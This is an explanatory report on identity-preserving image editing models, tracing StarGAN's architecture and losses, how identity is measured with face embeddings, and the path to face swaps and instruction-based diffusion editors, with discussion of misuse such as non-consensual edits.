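# Misuse of image translation models that alter faces and other images while keeping identity

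## What are identity-preserving image translation models?

An identity-preserving image translation model changes chosen features in a photo of a person, such as hair colour, age, expression or clothing, while keeping the person recognisable. StarGAN, a research model from 2017, could change a handful of labelled features in a small portrait. Current systems accept requests in ordinary words. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image models, though that figure includes all kinds of images, not only altered photos of people.

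Software can alter a holiday photo of a hypothetical woman, Anna, smiling on a beach in several ways. It can turn her brown hair blond or her smile into a frown. It can put another woman's face on Anna's head while keeping the tilt of the head, the sunlight and the sea, or put Anna's face on somebody else in a different photo. Anna can also upload the photo to an instruction-based editor, a model that alters a supplied photo according to a request in ordinary words, and type "give me a red raincoat". The typed request is a way of asking for a change rather than a separate kind of change, and the same editor can also attempt the new hair, the frown and the swapped face.

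### Translation, domains and GANs

The word "translation" comes from an analogy with language. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) pointed out that one scene can appear as a photo, a sketch or a map, much as one idea can appear in English or French. They defined image-to-image translation as turning one such representation into another. They used the same system design to turn day into night, sketches into photos and maps into aerial views, changing only the training data.

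*StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) defines the term more narrowly for faces, as changing a particular aspect of an image and keeping the rest. An attribute is a meaningful feature, such as hair colour or age, and an attribute value is one setting of it, such as blond. A domain is the set of all images that share a value, such as all photos of blond people. Making Anna blond means moving her photo from the brown-haired domain to the blond one. The values come from labels that people added to photo collections beforehand. Choi and colleagues used CelebA, which holds 202,599 photos of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each.

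The method of Isola and colleagues is hard to apply to face editing because it learns from matched pairs of images, such as a map and an aerial photo of the same streets. Nobody has photos of each celebrity taken at the same moment with both brown and blond hair. Face models therefore had to learn from two unmatched sets of photos, and StarGAN did this for several attributes with a single model.

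StarGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator makes images. The discriminator receives both real photos and generated images, and estimates the probability that each one is real. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. Training pushes the discriminator's estimate towards 1 for real photos and towards 0 for fakes, while it pushes the generator to make fakes that score close to 1. Each network learns from the other's improvements. In the basic form, the generator starts from random numbers, but *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Huang, Yu and Wang, 2018) explains that a designer can also give it a condition that steers the result. For face editing, the generator receives the photo and a label for the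 wanted domain.

A network trained only to get each pixel as close as possible to a correct answer tends to produce blurry images. Isola and colleagues explain that many different outputs are plausible, and the safest guess under a pixel-by-pixel score is their average, which is blurry even when each output is sharp. A discriminator rejects blurry images because real photos seldom look like that.

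A discriminator that checks only whether the output looks real and blond does not preserve Anna's identity, because the generator could pass by returning a convincing photo of another blond woman. To address this, Choi and colleagues added a training penalty that applies when the generator cannot turn the edited face back into the original. Most newer editors use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps, but they can also produce a realistic picture that follows the request and shows the wrong person.

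### Attribute editing and face swapping

Attribute editing changes a feature of a face but keeps the person's identity. A face swap puts one person's identity on another person's head and keeps the second person's pose and expression. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), who tested defences against both, distinguish them by their inputs. An attribute editor, written *G*(*x*, *c*), takes a photo *x* and a condition *c*, such as "older". A face-swapping model, written *G*(*x*ₛ, *x*ₜ), takes a source photo *x*ₛ that supplies the identity and a target photo *x*ₜ that supplies the pose, expression and lighting. They class StarGAN as an attribute editor, as does *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses StarGAN's output to illustrate that category.

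Both operations preserve an identity, but a swap preserves it at the expense of somebody else's. If Anna's face goes onto a stranger's body, the result looks like Anna doing what the stranger did. An attribute edit needs no stranger, only a photo of Anna. (Readers who go on to the technical papers should watch the word "target". For Li and colleagues it means the photo that receives a new face, while in some film-effects research it means the person whose face goes in.)

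Researchers disagree on whether changing a facial expression counts as attribute editing. Choi and colleagues treat "happy" and "angry" as domains like any other, and Baek and colleagues list expression among the attributes. Li and colleagues leave it out of attribute editing, and the review *Face Deepfakes* (2025) gives "expression swap" its own category. The distinction matters little for misuse because a changed expression leaves the person's identity the same, and this report counts it as attribute editing.

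Existing editing models also don't fully meet the definition. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) ran six instruction-based models on celebrity portraits and collected about a million images. All six models made unrequested changes, on average about 25 per 100 instructions. For example, a request for a bob cut often turned the hair brown as well. The models made more of these changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and to older people.

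Instruction-based editors have also made the two operations less distinct, because one product now does both. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) presents a specialised model for putting an actor's face into existing footage. Human raters thought its output looked more like the intended person than the output of any of twelve specialised rivals, but they preferred the likeness produced by GPT-Image, a general commercial model, in 62.6% of trials.

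### How researchers measure identity

People ultimately judge whether an edited photo still shows Anna. Researchers who need to score thousands of images use face recognition software instead. It converts each face into a face embedding, a list of numbers designed to be more similar for two photos of the same person than for photos of different people.

In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained such a network on triplets of photos, two of the same person and one of someone else. The network turns each face into a list of 128 numbers, and training adjusts it until the lists for the two matching photos are closer to each other than to the third, by at least a fixed margin. Two photos are then judged to show the same person if the distance between their lists is below a threshold. *ArcFace* (2018), the model behind many of the identity scores in this field, places faces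 on a sphere and separates people by angle.

To score an edit, one computes the embedding before and after and compares the two. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Baek and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get an identity distance. Here is an invented example, with three numbers per face in place of 128:

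| Photo | Embedding | Similarity to the original | Identity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, original | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Anna with blond hair | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Anna's photo with a stranger's face | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Each of these lists has length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products, which for the blond version is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.64. Schroff and colleagues use the squared straight-line distance, which here is twice the identity distance. This gives 0.72 for the blond version and 2 for the swap. A threshold of 1.1 correctly sorted the example pairs they show, and under that threshold the blond version still counts as Anna but the swap does not.

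A score of 0.64 is about what another genuine photo of Anna would get, and should not be read as a percentage of likeness. Two genuine photos of one person never score 1, because the light, angle and expression differ. Cheng and colleagues used ArcFace to measure these scores for 240 people. Another real photo of the same person scored 0.677 on average, and a photo of a different person scored 0.011.

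Current editors score near that level after one edit, but their scores fall with further edits. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) compared edited faces with an average over several photos of the person. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 0.68 and a competitor, NB2, scored 0.62. Over a series of four edits, each applied to the result of the last, GPT-Image-2 fell from about 0.71 to 0.53. Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells an add-on for preserving identity, and their benchmark ranks that add-on first. Nair and colleagues, who have no such product in their test, also found that similarity fell. For most of the models they tested, similarity over a four-edit session was on average 22 to 33% below that of the unedited portrait. For most models, hair edits reduced similarity the least and turning the head reduced it the most, which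 makes sense because the model has to invent parts of the face that the photo didn't show. One older model, Flux-Dev, lost more than 80% and in effect returned a different person.

These numbers depend heavily on the set-up, so ranking scores from different papers together would be misleading. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026), which compares the input photo directly with the output, reports a similarity of only 0.39 for a GPT editor working on an unmasked face.

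Recognition software and people judge likeness somewhat differently. Cheng and colleagues note that an embedding can give a high score to a face with the wrong mouth or jaw, and that hairstyle affects the score. In their comparison, the face-swapping program InSwapper scored 0.715, higher than a real photo of the person, but human raters found the MYSTIQUE result, which scored 0.601, the better likeness in about 98% of trials. *Finding your Lookalike* (2018) reports that embeddings separate "not similar at all" from "somewhat similar" very well, but that their ordering of faces that are already close agreed with human judgements only 66% of the time.

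Human raters can also misjudge likeness. In 87% of Cheng and colleagues' trials, people picked the same image as the better likeness and the more realistic one, so they may overrate the likeness of a realistic image. Ren and colleagues argue that strangers are poor judges of likeness, and for part of their study the only raters were the subjects and people who know them. Such raters are probably the right ones for studying misuse, because an altered photo usually does harm among the subject's classmates, colleagues and family.

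### Why recognisability matters

When a model edits a photo of Anna, the result is still a picture of Anna, whereas a face generated from scratch shows no real person. Viewers will associate her with whatever the edit adds, whether a different expression, different clothes or no clothes, and she has to deal with the consequences. This separates the misuse of these models from the wider problem of fake images. It also explains why one photo from a public profile can be enough to make somebody a target, as happened when users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok alter other people's pictures.

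People may still recognise someone in an edited image that has a low identity score. Ren and colleagues observe that people also recognise each other by build, posture and other cues outside the face. An edit that lowers the score may leave all of those cues unchanged, along with the room in the background and the name in the caption.

In their StarGAN experiments, Choi and colleagues changed hair colour, gender, age, skin tone and expression in face crops of 128 by 128 pixels. They did not alter clothing or bodies, so the experiments do not show that StarGAN could do what later tools do.

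Legitimate uses often rely on preserving identity too. Film studios want to put an actor's face on a stunt double or in a reshoot, which is why Netflix researchers helped build MYSTIQUE. Shoppers want to see how new glasses or a new hair colour would look on them. *Face Deepfakes* also mentions therapeutic applications of face swapping. Other uses need to remove identity while keeping the scene useful. *Assessing the Use of Face Swapping Methods as Face Anonymizers in Videos* (2025) looks at replacing people's faces in footage so that others can work with it. Developers also use altered images to add variety to scarce training data, and *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) and its applications* (2021) covers uses of the underlying technique in medical imaging and remote sensing, where the images may not contain faces.

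A ban on the capability itself would therefore also affect the studio and the optician. The same software may perform the same operation on images of an actor who signed a contract and of a student whose classmate copied her profile picture. The two cases differ in consent and in what the resulting image shows. The remaining questions are what the models can do to a photo of a real person, what people have done with them, and what limits the harm.

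## How does StarGAN change a face and keep the person recognisable?

Before StarGAN, several editors that learned from unmatched photos needed a separate network for every kind of change. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which connects two domains with two generators, such as one that turns brown hair blond and another that does the reverse. Translating between every pair of *k* domains this way takes *k*(*k* − 1) generators, so four domains need 12 and eight facial expressions need 56. Choi and colleagues also point out that each generator learns only from the photos in its own two domains, although it could also learn what faces look like from photos in the others.

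StarGAN uses one generator to translate images between all domains. The generator takes a photo *x* and a target label *c*, and returns the edited photo *G*(*x*, *c*). Training picks the target label at random each time, so the same network learns every edit. The name comes from the star shape formed by drawing the generator at the centre with every domain connected to it.

### Inside the two networks

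A colour photo consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. StarGAN adds one more grid for each entry in the label and fills it with that entry's value, for example all ones for "blond". Every position in the image therefore includes the whole label.

The generator shrinks the 128 by 128 grid to 32 by 32 and computes 256 numbers for each remaining position. Six residual blocks then each add a correction to this grid instead of replacing it, and two more layers enlarge it to full size. The small grid still has the layout of the face. Choi and colleagues suspect that this is why StarGAN kept identity better than IcGAN. That earlier editor also covered all the attributes with one model, but it compressed the face into a short list of numbers and lost the layout.

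The discriminator has two outputs. One scores how real the image looks, patch by patch. The other estimates which domains the image belongs to.

### The three losses

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. StarGAN's generator has three, and the first, the adversarial loss, rewards realism. Huang and colleagues explain a weakness of the original GAN formula: once the discriminator rejects fakes with near certainty, the loss goes flat, and the generator gets no information about which way to change. Choi and colleagues therefore trained StarGAN with the Wasserstein form, in which the discriminator gives a score without upper or lower bound in place of a probability:

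adversarial loss = average score of real photos − average score of edited photos − 10 × gradient penalty

The discriminator is trained to raise this number and the generator to lower it, which the generator can do only by making edits that score higher. The last term, the gradient penalty, stops the discriminator from widening the gap for ever by multiplying all its scores. It penalises the squared difference between 1 and the steepness of the score at a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. The discriminator is updated five times for each update of the generator.

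The domain classification loss makes the edit match the requested label, and each network has its own version. For a real photo *x* with original label *c*′, the discriminator's loss is −log *D*(*c*′ | *x*), which is small when the discriminator gives the correct label a high probability. For an edited photo, the generator's loss is −log *D*(*c* | *G*(*x*, *c*)), which is small when the discriminator gives the requested label *c* a high probability. The discriminator learns to classify labels such as "blond" from real photos only.

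The third loss, for reconstruction, is the penalty that keeps the generator from returning some other blond woman:

reconstruction loss = average of ‖*x* − *G*(*G*(*x*, *c*), *c*′)‖₁

Reading the formula from the inside out, the generator first gives Anna blond hair, then is trained to reconstruct the original image from that output and the label "brown". The bars with the small 1 stand for the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the original and the reconstruction. Zhu and colleagues introduced this requirement, called cycle consistency, because training without matched pairs leaves far too many acceptable answers. CycleGAN needs two generators to complete the cycle, while StarGAN uses the same one twice.

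The generator's total is the adversarial loss, plus 1 times the classification loss, plus 10 times the reconstruction loss.

Here is one training step with invented numbers, counting only the label "blond" in the classification loss. The generator turns Anna's dark hair blond. The discriminator gives "blond" a probability of 0.8, so the classification loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The generator then restores the dark hair with a mean error of 0.05 per pixel value. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this is about six brightness steps out of 255. The error has a weight of 10, so it adds 0.5 to the loss. The edited photo gets a realism score of 0.3, which lowers the loss by 0.3. The table compares this edit with two equally realistic ways of cheating.

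| Generator's output | Realism | Classification | Reconstruction × 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna with blond hair | −0.3 | 0.22 (probability 0.8) | 0.5 (error 0.05) | 0.42 |
| A different blond woman | −0.3 | 0.05 (probability 0.95) | 4.0 (error 0.4) | 3.75 |
| Anna's photo, unchanged | −0.3 | 3.91 (probability 0.02) | 0 (error 0) | 3.61 |

The image of the stranger has the most convincing blond hair of the three, but the generator cannot reconstruct Anna's original photo from it. The unchanged photo is easy to restore, but the hair isn't blond. Training then adjusts the generator's parameters slightly to lower the total loss, and repeats this with the next batch of photos.

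### Why the face survives

None of these losses measures identity, and StarGAN's training uses no face recognition software or face embedding. DIAT, one of the models that Choi and colleagues used for comparison, does have an identity loss, which penalises changes in features extracted by a network trained on face recognition. In StarGAN, Anna stays recognisable because the generator must be able to undo its own edit, and the easiest way to do that is to leave most of the photo alone.

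A generator can also meet this requirement, however, by storing the original photo invisibly in its output. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photos and 1,000 maps. One photo showed a white roof with black dots. The map made from it was plain grey in that spot, yet the photo that CycleGAN rebuilt from the map had all the dots. The map stored them in a faint, fine-grained pattern. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 was enough to disrupt the reconstruction, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found similar hidden signals in other translation models that train with cycle consistency, but did not test StarGAN.

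In *A recurrent cycle consistency loss for progressive face-to-face synthesis*, Sanchez and Valstar (2020) tested the trained StarGAN model that Choi and colleagues had released. They used it to give a face black hair, then fed the output back in and requested blond hair. StarGAN returned the original photo instead, and it did so whichever attribute they requested second. An edited StarGAN face therefore contains enough invisible information to rebuild the photo it came from, so a low reconstruction loss is weaker evidence that the visible face has kept the person's identity than it seems. In principle, a generator could show a stranger's face and hide the information needed to rebuild the original in a faint pattern. StarGAN's outputs still look like the original person, probably because its design makes small changes to a photo much easier than generating a new face.

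Sanchez and Valstar also retrained StarGAN with an extra loss that penalises mismatches between an edit made in two steps and the same edit made in one. This also improved single edits. A standard measure of the statistical distance between real and generated images, where lower is better, fell from 22.8 to 16.2 for age and from 28.6 to 25.6 for blond hair.

In *The GAN that Warped* (2018), Vicente, Dorta and colleagues measured how much identity StarGAN preserves. They retrained it on five features, such as a smile or a big nose, and used a FaceNet model to compare the faces before and after editing. On their scale, an unedited photo scores 1 and a score below −0.2 indicates two different people. StarGAN averaged 0.65, so by this test its subjects remained recognisable. The team's own model scored 0.81, but it can only stretch and squash the original photo, so it cannot change hair colour.

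Vicente and colleagues also found that raising the weight on the classification loss made the requested feature more evident and the person less recognisable, which is the trade-off between the rows of the table above. They used a weight of 0.25 for StarGAN, while Choi and colleagues used 1, so the original setting probably preserves identity somewhat less well on these features.

StarGAN also changed things that weren't part of the request, such as skin tone and background colour. Vicente and colleagues trace part of this to the label, which lists every attribute the finished image should have without marking which ones are new. If a person is smiling slightly and the request is for a bigger nose, the label also contains "smiling", so StarGAN intensifies the smile. Labels that mark each attribute as "add", "remove" or "leave alone" made the edits more local and raised the identity score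 to 0.70.

How recognisable a person stays also depends on which attribute is changed, though the best evidence comes from models other than StarGAN. Banerjee, Aggarwal and Ross (2022), in *Can GAN-induced Attribute Manipulations Impact Face Recognition?*, edited 2,641 CelebA photos of 853 people with AttGAN and STGAN, two editors that also work from labels. They set the face matcher ArcFace to accept 1% of pairs showing different people, and it missed 25% of pairs showing the same person even without editing. It missed 39% after AttGAN made the hair blond, 47% after it changed the apparent sex, and 98% after it added glasses. With STGAN, adding glasses raised the figure to only 31%, and making the hair blond lowered it slightly, to 21%. The AttGAN result for glasses is therefore probably due more to how that model draws them than to glasses in general.

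### Joining two photo collections

Choi and colleagues trained StarGAN on two collections with very different origins. CelebA, introduced in the previous section, covers 10,177 people. MMLAB, the Hong Kong laboratory that compiled it, states on its page *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* that the images come from the internet, that it does not own them, and that they may be used only for non-commercial research.

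The Radboud Faces Database (RaFD) is a collection of studio photos. *Presentation and validation of the Radboud Faces Database* (2010) explains that psychologists wanted pictures in which expression, gaze and head position vary systematically and everything else stays constant. According to Radboud University, 67 models, some of them children, learned to pose eight expressions with guidance from a specialist in coding facial movements. Each model posed every expression with three gaze directions while cameras recorded three angles, which gives 67 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 4,824 photos. The university allows staff of accredited universities to use the photos for non-commercial research.

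CelebA has labels for hair, gender and age but not for anger or fear, and RaFD has labels for expressions but not for hair. Half of the original label *c*′ is therefore unknown for every photo. This is a problem for the reconstruction loss, because the generator needs the complete label to reconstruct the original photo.

The solution is a mask vector, a short code that tells the generator which part of the label counts. The full label becomes [CelebA attributes, RaFD expressions, mask]. If Anna's photo were in CelebA, its label would look like this, in the order black, blond, brown, male, young:

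- attributes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), for a young woman with brown hair
- expressions all 0, because nobody labelled them
- mask (1, 0), meaning "use the first part and disregard the second"

The label for a RaFD photo has zeros for the attributes, a 1 for its expression and the mask (0, 1). Training alternates between the collections, and the discriminator's classification loss covers only the current collection's labels.

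After training, a user can combine Anna's photo with the label "angry" and the mask (0, 1), even though no CelebA photo had an expression label. This works because a single generator learned from RaFD which changes the discriminator classifies as anger, and from CelebA how to produce sharp faces with varied hair, lighting and backgrounds. A StarGAN trained only on RaFD gave CelebA faces a reasonable expression, but the pictures were blurry and had grey backgrounds like the RaFD studio. The jointly trained version did not have this problem.

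Choi and colleagues then deliberately used the wrong mask. They requested an expression but set the mask to (1, 0), which made the generator ignore the expression label and use the attribute labels instead. Those labels were all zeros, and a zero for "young" means old, so the face aged and its expression did not change.

### What the experiments found

For the main tests on CelebA, Choi and colleagues set aside 2,000 photos and trained on the rest. Training took about a day on one NVIDIA Tesla M40 graphics processor. A version for images of 256 by 256 pixels, instead of 128 by 128, took seven days to train.

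In the StarGAN paper's user studies, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared edits of the same photo by StarGAN, DIAT, CycleGAN and IcGAN. They picked the best edit, considering realism, the quality of the requested change and preservation of identity together. After checks for careless answers, 146 workers remained in the study of single changes and 100 in the study of combined changes. Random choice would give each model 25% of the votes.

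| Requested change | Votes for StarGAN | Votes for the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 66.2% | 20.0% (CycleGAN) |
| Gender | 39.1% | 31.4% (DIAT) |
| Age | 70.6% | 13.3% (CycleGAN) |
| Hair and gender | 47.4% | 20.4% (DIAT) |
| Hair and age | 61.5% | 15.6% (DIAT) |
| Gender and age | 49.8% | 20.3% (IcGAN) |
| All three | 52.2% | 20.3% (IcGAN) |

StarGAN received the most votes in every comparison, narrowly for gender and by a wide margin for the other edits. Each vote covered three criteria, so the results do not measure identity preservation alone. A worker could prefer a sharp picture of a slightly altered person. CycleGAN may also have been at an extra disadvantage in the combined edits because it had to make them one after another, and Sanchez and Valstar's experiment suggests that a second edit works poorly on outputs that contain a hidden signal.

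Being voted the best of four also doesn't mean that an edit looks real. Vicente and colleagues tested this with their retrained version. After showing workers typical failures, they showed them one image at a time and asked whether it was real. By majority vote, workers judged 52% of the StarGAN edits real, compared with 95% of untouched photos. This seems a fair estimate of how convincing the method was on small portraits when people were looking for fakes. Casual viewers might well be less critical.

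To test expression changes, Choi and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise RaFD expressions, which it did with 99.55% accuracy, and then applied it to neutral faces that each model had given a new expression. It misclassified 2.12% of StarGAN's faces, 4.10% of DIAT's, 5.99% of CycleGAN's and 8.07% of IcGAN's. Choi and colleagues attribute StarGAN's lower error rate to the amount of training data it can use. RaFD has only about 500 training images per expression, so a model that handles two domains at a time learns from about 1,000, while StarGAN learns from about 4,000. StarGAN also used only 53.2 million parameters, a seventh of DIAT's total and a fourteenth of CycleGAN's. The test shows that a classifier can recognise the new expressions on evenly lit studio portraits, but it doesn't measure whether the face still looks like the same person.

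### What StarGAN cannot do, and the question of misuse

StarGAN can change only the attributes it was trained on, and users can't request others by typing a description. Adding an attribute means finding labelled photos and training the model again. According to Sanchez and Valstar, StarGAN handles only faces seen from the front. The method can also be used on other kinds of images, and Lei, Qiu and colleagues (2020) mention in their review *Generative Adversarial Network for Image Synthesis* that researchers have applied it to MRI scans. But when Vicente and colleagues tried to change the size of birds' beaks, using 2,325 training photos, StarGAN's results were poor.

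StarGAN also produces only one output for a given photo and label. The label "blond" always gives Anna the same blond hair, with no choice of shade or style. Choi, Uh and colleagues later removed this restriction in *StarGAN v2*.

The categories are also crude. CelebA's labels are yes or no, so a person is male or female, young or old. The "Age" edit switches a face between young and old and can't target a specific age such as 60. Some of the labels also don't match what people see. When Vicente and colleagues showed workers unedited CelebA photos and asked about the labelled feature, the majority answer matched the label for 88% of the photos for smiling, 56% for narrowed eyes and only 36% for pointy noses. A model trained on such labels learns the annotators' idea of a pointy nose, even if other people don't share it.

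In their paper, Choi and colleagues do not discuss misuse, safeguards, or consent from the people whose photos a user might edit. They end by hoping that others will build "interesting image translation applications". The conditions on CelebA and RaFD restrict what researchers may do with the photos, but they put no technical limit on the use of the trained model, which was available to download.

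StarGAN seems suited to fairly modest kinds of abuse. Someone could make a woman in a small portrait look contemptuous, older or male. Banerjee and colleagues worry instead that people could use attribute editors to alter photos in identity documents, either to hide who they are or to pass as somebody else. Their experiments bear more on hiding identity than on impersonation, because they measured failures to recognise the same person.

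Research on misuse has mainly used StarGAN to test methods that try to protect photos from editing. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026) includes it among the representative deepfake models and lists 5,357 citations for it. *Defending Deepfake via Texture Feature Perturbation* (2025) tested its defence on a StarGAN with the original options of black hair, blond hair, brown hair, gender and age. These laboratory tests used faces from research collections, and they are not evidence that anyone used StarGAN to harm a real person.

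## How did face editing become possible with one photo and a typed request?

StarGAN could change Anna's face only in ways that somebody had labelled beforehand. A user could not ask to see her in a red raincoat, on another street or with another woman's body. Researchers and hobbyists took about eight years to remove these limits, working on three fairly separate problems: editing attributes better, swapping faces, and generating pictures from text. Current editors can do all three with one photo and a sentence.

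### Style codes in place of labels

StarGAN v2 (2019) replaces StarGAN's label with a style code, a list of 64 numbers that describes one look within a domain. Choi and colleagues built two networks that produce this code. A mapping network computes it from random numbers, so each new set of numbers gives Anna a different hairstyle. A style encoder computes it from a reference photo, so Anna can get the fringe and make-up of the woman in that photo.

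The generator applies the code through adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), a technique that also matters for face swapping. The network represents a photo as many channels, which are grids of numbers that respond to different visual patterns. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) explain in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* that AdaIN first rescales each channel to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then multiplies it by one number and adds another, both taken from the style. Suppose a channel contains 2, 4 and 6. Rescaling gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and a style that multiplies by 3 and adds 10 turns these into 6.3, 10 and 13.7. The pattern across the face stays the same, but its strength depends on the style.

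Training keeps StarGAN's requirement that the generator can undo its own edit, and adds two losses. One penalises the generator if the style encoder can't recover the requested code from the finished picture. The other rewards it for turning two different codes into visibly different pictures.

Choi and colleagues labelled faces only as "male" or "female". Their model learned hairstyles, beards, make-up and apparent age without labels for these, which removed most of the annotation work. Training took about three days on one graphics processor.

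The pictures also improved a great deal. On celebrity faces of 256 by 256 pixels, the statistical distance from real photos fell from 98.4 with the original StarGAN design to 13.7 with StarGAN v2. In the example that Choi and colleagues show, the original design did little more than add make-up. They write that StarGAN v2 preserves identity, but they support this only with example pictures. They measured realism, variety and the match with the reference style, but didn't run face recognition on the results, so it is unclear how often a person stays recognisable after such large changes.

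### Face swaps: from two videos to one photo

The original deepfake method is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a face into a short code, then rebuilds the face from it. Li and colleagues describe its unusual design, in which two decoders share one encoder. Suppose someone wants to put Anna's face on an actress. One decoder learns to rebuild only Anna's face and the other only the actress's, so each learns what one woman looks like. The shared encoder learns features common to both faces, such as the tilt of the head, the expression and the lighting. To make the swap, the program encodes a picture of the actress and passes the code to Anna's decoder, which draws Anna's face with the actress's expression.

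This method needed many pictures of both people and a new round of training for every pair. *FaceForensics++* (2019), which introduced a collection of manipulated videos for testing deepfake detectors, describes the training as very time-consuming, even though the default input was only 64 pixels wide. The results were also often blurry. *MesoNet* (2018), a study of deepfake detection, attributes the blur to the compression, because a short code holds little fine detail.

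Hobbyists then made the method easier to use. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) presents a free program that finds and aligns the faces, trains the network and blends the new face into the video. The user supplies two videos, and the expressions in them don't have to match. According to the paper, more footage generally gives better results. Petrov and colleagues limited training to three hours on a single consumer graphics card when they compared DeepFaceLab with other programs, and they used a lightweight model that draws faces of 96 by 96 pixels. Users needed much less skill than before, but they still needed footage of the victim and hours of computing.

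A different design removed both requirements. *SimSwap* (2021) presents a model that can put any face on any other without first being trained on those two people. According to *Facke* (2022), a survey that rebuilt the model, a ready-made face recognition network first turns the source photo into a face embedding. A series of blocks then inserts the embedding into the target picture with AdaIN, much as StarGAN v2 inserts a style.

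One photo is enough because the two networks have already learned the general task from other people's faces. The recognition network can summarise a face it has never seen, and the generator can draw a face from that summary. FSGAN worked without training for each person before SimSwap did, according to Li and colleagues. But extracting an identity and inserting it has become the dominant design, according to *ID-Eraser* (2026).

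Unlike StarGAN, SimSwap is trained with an identity loss, which uses the same kind of embedding that researchers use to measure identity. A model trained to match an embedding can score well on that measure without looking right to people, which may explain InSwapper's surprisingly high score in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues.

A single embedding also doesn't capture everything about a face. Li and colleagues note that models like SimSwap transfer the inner face well but often get the shape of the face wrong. A swap still needs an existing picture to put the face in, so the user has to find one with a suitable scene and body.

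### Diffusion models and the return of paired photos

Diffusion models removed the limit to preset attributes. During training, a program adds a little random noise to a photo many times over:

noisier image = √(1 − β) × image + √β × random noise

If β is 0.02, each step multiplies the image by about 0.99 and adds noise with a weight of about 0.14. After enough steps, only noise is left. A network learns to predict the noise in each noisy image, and its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion also receives a caption, which steers the predictions towards pictures that fit the words. It can draw a raincoat because it learned from captioned pictures of raincoats, without anyone having to define a "raincoat"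 domain.

However, drawing a new woman in a raincoat is easier than adding a raincoat to a photo of Anna. A method called SDEdit adds noise to her photo and then removes it, guided by a new caption. More noise allows a bigger change but destroys more of the original face. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) found in *InstructPix2Pix* that SDEdit struggled to preserve identity when the change was large. SDEdit also needs a description of the whole finished picture instead of a request. Other early methods required the user to mark the area to be changed, collect several pictures of the person, or retrain the model on the photo. Early diffusion editors could therefore make more kinds of changes than StarGAN, but they took more skill to use.

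InstructPix2Pix removed these demands. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) describes it as the first study to learn image editing from human instructions. Such a model needs examples of a photo, an instruction and the correct result. As with brown-haired and blond photos of the same celebrity, hardly any such examples existed, so Brooks and colleagues generated them:

1. They took 700 image captions and wrote an edit for each by hand. For "girl with horse at sunset", the instruction was "change the background to a city", and the new caption mentioned a city.
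2. They trained the language model GPT-3 on these examples, and it produced more than 450,000 others.
3. Stable Diffusion drew a "before" and an "after" picture for each pair of captions. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt kept the two alike by reusing part of the model's internal calculations.
4. For each pair of captions, they generated 100 pairs of pictures and used a model that compares images with text to filter out those whose change didn't match the change in the captions.

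They then trained a diffusion model to predict the noise added to the "after" picture, given the "before" picture and the instruction. Although all its training pictures were synthetic, the model also worked on real photos and on requests people had written. Cycle consistency was no longer necessary because the training data included an example of the correct result for each edit.

InstructPix2Pix balances the photo against the request with two weights:

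prediction = *a* + *s*₁ × (*b* − *a*) + *s*₂ × (*c* − *b*)

Here *a* is the noise the model predicts with neither the photo nor the instruction, *b* is its prediction with only the photo, and *c* is its prediction with both. Suppose these are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, which are invented values. If both weights are 1, the result is *c*, or 0.4. Raising only *s*₂ to 3 gives 0.6 and exaggerates the effect of the instruction, while raising only *s*₁ to 3 gives 0.8 and exaggerates the effect of the photo. Brooks and colleagues found that a higher *s*₂ makes the edit stronger and a higher *s*₁ keeps the picture closer to the original. StarGAN's loss weights involve a similar trade-off, but they are fixed once training ends, whereas *s*₁ and *s*₂ can be changed for every picture.

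An edit took seconds, and the user didn't have to mark an area, supply extra photos or retrain the model. The model could, at least in principle, put Anna in a raincoat, but it couldn't reliably change the viewpoint to show her from another side. It also had trouble moving objects and sometimes altered far more than the user had requested.

### Editors that move a person into a new scene

InstructPix2Pix stacks the original photo on top of the picture it is drawing, so each point in the photo lines up with the same point in the output. This works for changing colour but not pose. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible method. Its model converts the photo and the unfinished output into tokens, each representing a small part of an image, and puts them in one sequence. The instruction supplies more tokens. Through a mechanism called attention, each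 token can draw information from any other, so the part of the output that shows Anna's eye can use the eye in the photo even if her head has moved.

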